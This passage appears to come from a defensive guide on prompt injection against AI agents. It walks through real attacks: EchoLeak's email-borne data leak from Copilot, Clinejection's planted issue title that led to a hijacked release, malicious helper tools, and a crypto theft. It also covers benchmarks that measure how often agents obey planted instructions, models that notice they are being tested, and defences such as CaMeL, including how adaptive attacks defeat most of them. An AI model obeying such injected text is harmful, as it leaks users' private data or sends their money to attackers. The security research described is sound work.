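A malicious tool can also do exactly the job it advertises. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, calls its version of this attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting. An agent chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so a malicious tool can claim to prepare the input for a popular tool or to check its output, and the agent will run it just before or after the popular one. The malicious tool can then harvest private data the model passes to it, or pollute the task by returning altered information.

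Li and colleagues define such a tool by two properties. First, the agent's results with the tool must stay close in meaning to its results without it, so the user has little reason to be suspicious. Second, the tool must make its own selection more likely. If *T*\* is the set of tools that the agent would most probably choose in situation *S*, and *t* is the malicious tool, then

Pr(*T*\* ∪ {*t*} | *S*) ≥ Pr(*T*\* | *S*) + *ε*, with *ε* > 0.

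The agent is more likely to choose its usual tools together with the malicious one than to choose the usual tools alone.

In one demonstration, a helper tool formatted queries for a YouTube search tool, but when a query concerned a particular political candidate, it substituted a search for scandals about that candidate. An approval request would have shown a call to a plausible helper with ordinary arguments. The substitution could also take place on the attacker's server, so someone inspecting the tool's code would not find it.

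The researchers tested 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two widely used kits for building agents. Their software generated malicious tools to target each one and ran test agents with both. At least 75% of the real tools were vulnerable to this kind of hijacking. Among those, the attack could harvest data in 72% of cases and pollute results in 68%. These figures don't measure how many malicious tools are in circulation. The attack requires a developer to add the malicious tool to the agent. That could easily happen, since developers often import tools in bundles, volunteers write many of them, and some repositories accept submissions without vetting.

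Other software on the user's machine can interfere with an agent without planting any text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting one of its built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked. Any other browser extension could forge the click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the assistant was set to act without asking, the user would have seen nothing.

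### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can send them email. Ravia's team at the security research group Aim Labs showed that one email could make Copilot leak anything in its current conversation, including earlier messages and documents it had retrieved.

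The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and the researchers wrote the email so that many different questions would. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained private data. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. The attack got past Microsoft's injection detector, its filter for outside links and its restrictions on where images could come from. A rule requiring approval for outgoing email would not have stopped the leak either, because Copilot did not call a tool to send anything.

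Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft classified the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as critical, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack, so customers depended on Microsoft for the fix.

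An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes the attack as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

The programmer Simon Willison had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment that shares its title with Ravia's report, Willison (2025) blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The invoice assistant has all three. A reviewer can look for this combination on her map before running any tests.

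### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start a run by posting a report, and the host copied the report's title straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run any command on the machine it ran on.

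In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan (2026) tested the set-up on a copy of the project. In every attempt, the agent followed instructions planted in a title and installed software of his choosing. The agent's machine held few secrets, but it shared a store of reusable files with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant altered files in that store, wait for the nightly run and steal the publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's normal releases. He demonstrated the first step and worked out the others from the project's configuration. The route closely resembles Goel's scenario, in which a restricted agent reaches production credentials through an automated pipeline.

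He reported the flaw privately on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped its publishing processes from using the shared store and began replacing its credentials. He had also advised removing the agent's tools for running commands and editing files, which it didn't need for sorting reports.

However, Cline deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one still worked. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours and delivered no malicious code. Cline's code editor extensions were not affected.

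This was real misuse of a stolen credential, but the evidence that the thief used prompt injection is circumstantial. In records from 31 January to 3 February, adnanthekhan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared store. He thought the report-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

### What criminals have done so far

Criminals are experimenting with indirect prompt injection, but there is much less evidence of successful attacks than of attempts. Google searched archived monthly snapshots of the public web, each covering two to three billion pages, for planted instructions. It looked for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of the results and then checked them by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or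 efforts to guide AI readers or keep them away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste the victim's computing budget.

A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, though most were crude and looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no count for that category, so the percentage doesn't show how common such pages are. The archive also omits most social media, and the search could miss unfamiliar wording.

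Other investigators have found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first page it had observed using planted instructions to evade AI review of advertisements. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October, Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant.

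Hidden instructions do harm only if an agent reads and obeys them and has the tools to carry them out. Forcepoint found ten live injections on the web. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the company's Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, unlike an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments.

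Proofpoint found tools for making these attacks on sale in closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Proofpoint described the methods as still experimental and said that most reports of prompt injection came from research. It suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still works well. That would help explain why prompt injection ranks much lower in OWASP's incident records than in its experts' opinions.

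In a 2026 theft, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X that got two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. This is a borderline case of indirect injection because the attacker addressed the agents directly instead of hiding text in something they would read, but the agents were still confused deputies. Giskard (2026), a company that sells tests for AI systems, says that about 80% of the funds were recovered after the token's community identified the attacker.

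## Measuring how often an agent obeys injected instructions

The attacks on Copilot and Cline show that hidden instructions can redirect an agent. To estimate how often a particular agent will obey them, researchers plant instructions in a simulated mailbox, website or code repository and count the times the agent carries them out. The results vary widely, even for a single model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 obeyed in 0.07% of attempts in one test and 57% in another, so a published rate means little to a reviewer who doesn't know how the test worked.

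### Building a test case

To test the invoice assistant, a reviewer needs four things:

1. A legitimate task, such as summarising this week's invoices.
2. An injected goal, such as a payment to an account the company has never used, and a place to plant the instruction, such as an email attachment.
3. A simulated environment, with a mailbox of invented invoices and a payment tool that records payments without making them.
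4. A check on what the agent did. Here, a short program can search the simulated records for a payment to the attacker's account.

Benchmarks generate many cases by pairing tasks with injected goals. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 user tasks and 28 injected goals in three groups, and pairs each task with every goal in its group to get 560 cases. Each task appears nine or ten times, so the cases are not independent evidence. The researchers kept the injected goals simple so that agents could carry them out. Otherwise an agent might try to obey the attacker, fail, and be counted as having resisted.

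A program can easily check for a payment, but other outcomes are harder to define, so some benchmarks use a language model to judge the record of each run. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and had GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the attempts again. The two models agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 judged that harm had occurred and Haiku did not, so Haiku's verdicts may slightly undercount harmful attempts.

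The definition of success can matter far more than the choice of judge. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed a public challenge called LLMail-Inject, in which people submitted emails designed to hijack an email assistant that had defences in place. They traced how far each of the 370,724 submissions in the challenge's first phase got:

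| Stage reached | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% |
| The email got past the defence | 50.62% |
| The assistant called a tool | 11.11% |
| The attack succeeded completely | 0.814% |

Complete success required the assistant to send the right content to the right address. The researchers could have reported that half the attacks worked, a ninth, or fewer than one in a hundred, depending on how they defined success. About 3,000 emails succeeded even under the strictest definition.

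### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the injected goal. Researchers usually report it alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. They measure utility both in runs with no injection (utility without attack) and in runs that contain one (utility under attack).

Suppose the invoice assistant completes 45 of 50 ordinary tasks, so its utility without attack is 90%. The reviewer then runs 200 attack cases. The assistant pays the attacker in 10 of them, an attack success rate of 5%, and produces a correct summary in 160, a utility under attack of 80%. These two groups can overlap, because an agent can pay the attacker and still finish the summary. Dingeto and Leeney therefore also use a joint score that counts a run as good only if the attack fails and the user's task succeeds.

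Utility matters because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a defence called CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn for attack success and for both kinds of utility.

An agent may also do what the attacker wants without being attacked. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested whether hidden text could make a model approve a code change. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, approved 13% of the changes with no hidden text and 34% with a basic injection, so the injection accounts for about 21 of the 34 percentage points. Agents hardly ever pay an unknown account by chance, but they can give the approval, rating or recommendation an attacker wants, so tests of those outcomes need a baseline measured without the injection.

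### How small rates grow with repeated attempts

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends 10 emails has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance rises to about 50% with 69 emails and 63% with 100.

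Independence here means that the outcome of one attempt reveals nothing about the next. Real agents don't behave that way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model at three numbers of attempts, which can be set against the formula:

| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
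| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent obeys injected instructions 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. Its average rate is 5%, and at that rate the formula gives a near-certain chance of success after 100 attempts. But the attacker would succeed in only half of the scenarios, no matter how many attempts they made. Whenever scenarios differ like this, the formula overstates the risk from repeating the same kind of attack.

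An attacker who learns from failures can have the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Dingeto and Leeney measured this with an automated attacker. Allowing it to retry raised its success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and feedback on its failures added another 8.3. The test had only 96 cases, so the gain from feedback could be due to chance.

None of this affects an attacker who sends the same email to many companies and doesn't need to succeed at any particular one. If their agents each obey 0.1% of the time, he can expect one success per thousand companies, whether or not the outcomes are independent. For the owner of a single agent, the more useful figure is the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

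### From InjecAgent to AgentDyn

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for most later work. InjecAgent tests one step at a time. It gives the agent a tool result with an instruction planted in it and records what the agent does next. InjecAgent tested 30 agents. Hashmi and colleagues recount its now outdated scores for an agent based on GPT-4, which obeyed the planted instruction 24% of the time, or 47% when the attackers added text to reinforce it.

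AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues used for their attacks through tool descriptions, covers whole tasks, so an injection can take effect several steps after the agent reads it. The benchmark is still widely used and has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured an attack success rate of 21.2% for an undefended agent based on Qwen3-max in *ToolFence*, but they caution that results on one benchmark don't establish robustness to other kinds of attack.

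AgentDyn keeps AgentDojo's basic structure but has longer tasks that draw on more applications. Li, Wen and colleagues calculated averages per user task, which round to these figures:

| Benchmark | Steps | Applications involved | Tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 3.5 | 1.4 | 20 |
| AgentDyn | 7.1 | 3.2 | 33 |

Their main complaint about AgentDojo is that an agent can score well on it for the wrong reasons. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what the tools return. An agent that decides on its tool calls in advance and sticks to them will therefore resist most injections and still finish most tasks. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside content also does well, because the outside content in AgentDojo contains few instructions worth following.

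AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a notice on a checkout page asking it to log in first. AgentDyn planted attacks only where a real outsider could plausibly write, and left out personal details about the user that might have made the attacks more convincing. It tested 12 models and 10 defences, and concluded that nearly all the defences either let too many attacks through or prevented too much legitimate work.

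These tasks are closer to the invoice assistant's job than AgentDojo's are. A supplier may legitimately ask by email for a purchase order number on the next payment, and an assistant that ignored all such requests would be safe but not very useful.

### Business software, networks and long documents

Users often leave details for the agent to work out. *AutoDojo* classifies 42 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as leaving the action or some of its parameters open. AgentRedBench targets these gaps in 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has planted a note in the record that summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there. The user asked for an email, so only the recipient in the tool call looks out of place.

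Dingeto and Leeney had a model write new attack text for every run, with up to five attempts per scenario. Without a defence, attack success rates across eight models ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company as Sonnet, was near the top of that range at 79.5%.

The scenarios had passed through a filter based on Haiku, so Dingeto and Leeney treat the rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models. The ranking may not be entirely reliable either. If the filter kept scenarios in which Haiku had failed, it would have raised Haiku's rate more than the other models' rates.

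Two of the five attack types succeeded only 0–2% of the time on every model. In those scenarios the user had set an explicit limit, for instance by asking the agent to update only the description. A reviewer should therefore test with requests as loosely worded as those real users type, because carefully worded requests could make the agent look safer than it is.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help run computer networks. They read trouble tickets, alerts and chat messages, and may be able to change the configuration of live equipment. The benchmark has 130 scenarios: 40 ordinary ones, 40 with crude attacks, 40 with more plausible attacks such as a forged approval, and 10 in which a risky change has real approval. In each scenario, the agent chooses a single tool call.

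The test ran each of three small open models on the 80 attack scenarios, giving 240 attack cases. With no defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of them. Banning the configuration tool outright cut unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked all ten approved changes. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the 82.5% is a poor guide to how an agent built on a leading model would behave. The single-step design also leaves out attacks that begin with a harmless lookup and cause damage later.

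LongPIBench tests long inputs, from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model reviews a scientific paper, screens a CV, reviews code or summarises an email thread, and the input contains hidden text meant to influence the result. The benchmark tests what the model writes rather than its tool calls, but many agents act on this kind of judgement.

Liu and colleagues found that a simple attack combining known tricks worked on Llama-3.1-8B in every synthetic paper review, a third of code reviews and a quarter of email summaries. Text that pretended to come from someone in authority succeeded more often in the last two tasks, in 87% of code reviews and 70% of email summaries. On earlier benchmarks, attacks had succeeded close to 0% of the time against Meta SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection, but the combined attack succeeded against it in every synthetic paper review.

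The researchers blame the length of the documents. That is probably part of the explanation, but the task seems to matter too, since results for the same model differ widely between tasks. A review already requires the model to produce an evaluation, and a planted sentence may only need to shift that evaluation.

### Published rates for current models

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced that model's successor on 9 November. The Fable 5.1 figures still show how much a rate depends on the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards:

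| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of attacks from public competitions | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Older version of Shade, an automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
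| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

"Computer use" means the agent operates a graphical interface, much as a person would with a mouse and keyboard. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions. The browser test adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

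The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several different models. Gray Swan also trains Shade, an attack system that improves with practice. For the coding tests, it trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that Shade would later attack. Anthropic considers this useful for a stress test, but more of an advantage than real attackers have.

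The two coding results with the stronger Shade show why a reviewer needs both ways of counting. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. That reduction helps a lot if the owner would notice a string of failed attacks and respond, but very little if the attacker can try 200 times unnoticed.

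The coding figures also describe more than one model. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving a cyberattack, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed none of the injections, but the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the remaining injections may have been easier to resist. A company that deploys Fable 5.1 gets both models, so its reviewer should focus on their combined result.

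Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In computer-use tests, Claude Opus 5 obeyed instructions injected by Shade in 0.18% of attempts when it reasoned before acting and in 3.57% when it did not. Gray Swan found that earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run the Claude 5 models with reasoning on, and corrected the error for this system card. A reviewer who relies on a published rate should check that the agent runs with the same settings as in the test.

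OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August results for GPT-5.6, a model older than GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A company that quoted only the figure for direct attacks would make its agent look much more resistant to attack than it is.

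Gray Swan's benchmark is the best recent comparison for Google's models. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate for any model from outside Anthropic. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

### Which figures can be compared

The Gray Swan results are the fairest comparison between companies, because every model faced attacks from the same collection with the same number of attempts. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because contestants tailor their attacks to the target model, which would have put those models at a disadvantage.

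Test conditions still differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without protection specific to prompt injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards that could only have helped those models. Gray Swan did not test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on the computer-use scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred, so Qwen's overall rate may look better. Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own models did best, but an outside company ran the tests.

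A reviewer can compare Claude models with each other within each Shade test. She can't conclude that Claude is safer from OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.64% for browser use, because the attackers, tasks and environments all differ. AgentRedBench's 32% isn't comparable with either figure, because that benchmark allows five attempts and uses scenarios selected to be difficult.

Rankings may also change with the test method. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, tested the safety of closed models with single messages and with longer exchanges, and the two methods ranked the models differently. In Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade but far worse against the stronger version. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts with the older version and 90.93% with the stronger one.

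### What a low rate leaves open

A rate of zero is compatible with a real weakness. When an attack fails in all of *n* independent tests, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

For Fable 5.1's clean result in 110 browser scenarios, this gives an upper limit of 3.4%. That limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

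How often injected instructions succeed can vary widely with the tool an agent is using. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Fable 5.1 did much worse at coding than at computer use against Shade, but on Gray Swan's benchmark it did worse at computer use, where the attack success rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. A reviewer therefore can't assume that one kind of tool is always safer, and none of the published tests includes the payment tool she is reviewing.

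Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and its resistance to injection may vary as well. If a company's suppliers write in Polish and Turkish, its test cases should include both languages. Attackers can also disguise an instruction, as a thief did when he or she used Morse code to empty a cryptocurrency wallet.

A fixed set of attacks shows how well the agent resists known attacks. Anthropic warns that such tests can give false comfort, because a determined attacker will look for something new. An adaptive attacker like Shade simulates that threat more closely, but it may be stronger than most real criminals, who don't know the details of the agent and risk discovery each time they fail. The true rate for a given company probably lies between the results of the two kinds of test, and the published figures don't narrow it down much further.

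Finally, the model may realise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts from a general audit of its behaviour, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

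The audit was not an injection test, but a model may recognise a simulated mailbox full of invented suppliers as a test just as easily. A model that suspects a test might take more care than it would in ordinary use, which would make the measured rate too low. It might also obey an injection because it believes no real money is at stake, which would make the rate too high. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

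## Judging defences against prompt injection

Many defences are available for agents that sometimes obey planted instructions. Developers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but most failed badly once researchers designed attacks to defeat them. The defences that held up best limit what outside text can affect instead of trying to recognise attacks, though some of them make the agent much less useful.

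### What each kind of defence assumes

Developers can defend an agent in the model itself, in the text it reads, or in the software that carries out its tool calls.

Defences based on prompting or training rely on the model learning to tell instructions from data. Spotlighting, for example, puts markers around outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Training methods such as StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of injected text. This requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model depends on the model's developer to do this training.

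A model trained to resist prompt injection may not resist attacks unlike its training examples. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that these examples are usually written by hand or from templates, whereas classical adversarial training searches for the inputs that a model handles worst. Resistance can also depend on how an attack reaches the model. *TRACER* (2026) describes a model trained to resist malicious follow-up messages. Attacks sent as follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when they arrived as retrieved documents.

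Filters depend on injected text looking different from legitimate text. Most are small classifiers that score text before the agent reads it and remove whatever looks like an injection. An owner can add one without changing the agent. In a test with a simulated bank, the filter PIGuard stripped an obvious command out of a bill. It then let through a bill that contained no commands but gave the attacker's account as the one to pay, and the agent paid it. As Li and colleagues note, approving a text doesn't establish that the recipient of a later payment is authorised.

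System-level defences assume that trusted information, mainly the user's request, is enough to work out what the agent may do. Progent has a model write a policy for the task, which ordinary code enforces. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls and checks each step against it. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from outside content rather than the user. None has to recognise an attack, but all have trouble with vague requests.

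### CaMeL step by step

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, so that the one that plans never reads outside text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) adds a way to track data through the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice assistant to summarise this week's invoices and email the summary to her manager, Ana:

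1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mailbox tool and stores the invoices in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from the invoices, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a summary or a specific value, such as an amount.
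4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

A simplified version of the program might look like this:

```
invoices = read_inbox("invoices received this week")
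summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", invoices)
send_email("ana@company.example", summary)
```

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, in the second line of the program. That model may write a false summary as a result, but it can't call the payment tool, and the program has no payment step.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. They call an agent CaMeL-secure under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the policies apply to every tool call.

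The policies become essential when a task depends on an outside value. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the plan must include a payment to some account. If the account number comes from the email, a fraudster can redirect the money without changing the plan. A policy could accept account numbers only from the supplier database, but the payment would then be only as safe as that database, where suppliers fill in part of their own records.

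Outside text can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. If the program pays invoices marked urgent today and leaves the rest until Friday, anyone who sends an invoice can mark it urgent to get paid today. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

A plan's branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan sends a supplier one of two fixed messages, depending on the quarantined model's answer to a question about private notes. Neither message contains private data, so neither has a tag that would stop it, but the supplier learns the answer from which message arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tags which follow data but not branching can't prevent this leak in every plan.

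Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions as trusted. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a malicious description, which the privileged model would read while writing its plan. It also doesn't automatically hold when one CaMeL agent hands work to another, because text that the first agent treated as data can become part of the second agent's instructions.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL makes agents worse at completing tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks that an orchestrator shares among four sub-agents, with every agent running CaMeL. Utility fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

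*AutoDojo* found that CaMeL reduced utility on AgentDojo tasks by between 25 and 51 points for five models, most of them small. This is hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Part of the difference probably comes from which model writes the plans. A reviewer should ask for utility to be measured with the model the owner intends to use.

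Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before that output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, but someone has to do it for each tool and also write the policies. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more changeable tasks, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tools.

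CaMeL is also slow. Li and colleagues measured a runtime overhead of 12.95× for CaMeL, compared with 1.63× for their own defence, ToolFence.

CaMeL suits some tasks badly, however good the model is. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the list determines the actions, so the privileged model can't plan them without reading it. An agent that works through a graphical interface has a similar problem, since it normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having the privileged model write a plan for everything that might appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction.

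Policies also help less when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A policy can judge a call to "send email" by its recipient, but a call to "click" contains only a position on the screen. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement.

CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single call breaks that rule, so a policy that checks single calls can't enforce it. If a policy refuses the last step of a long plan, the owner has also already paid for the earlier steps. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against such rules before the first tool call.

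### Simpler ways to isolate outside text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six designs that follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Two of the six are Willison's pair of models and the kind of program CaMeL writes. The other four are simpler:

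- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. This suits a help desk that mostly sends people to the right page.
- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. Planted text can't add a call, but it can change what goes into one, such as the body of an email.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. If the agent is collecting this month's invoices, a malicious file can do no more than get itself counted as an invoice.
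- Context minimisation: the host turns the user's request into a database query, for example, and then deletes the request before the model writes its answer. This guards against hostile text in the request itself.

These patterns only work for agents with a fairly narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this limit acceptable because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

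### Twelve defences against determined attackers

An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence it targets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used automated methods that improved an attack over many rounds, and held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

Two of the 12 defences mainly deal with users who try to get harmful material out of a model, and a third, Data Sentinel, had a different measure of success. The results for the other nine were as follows:

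| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

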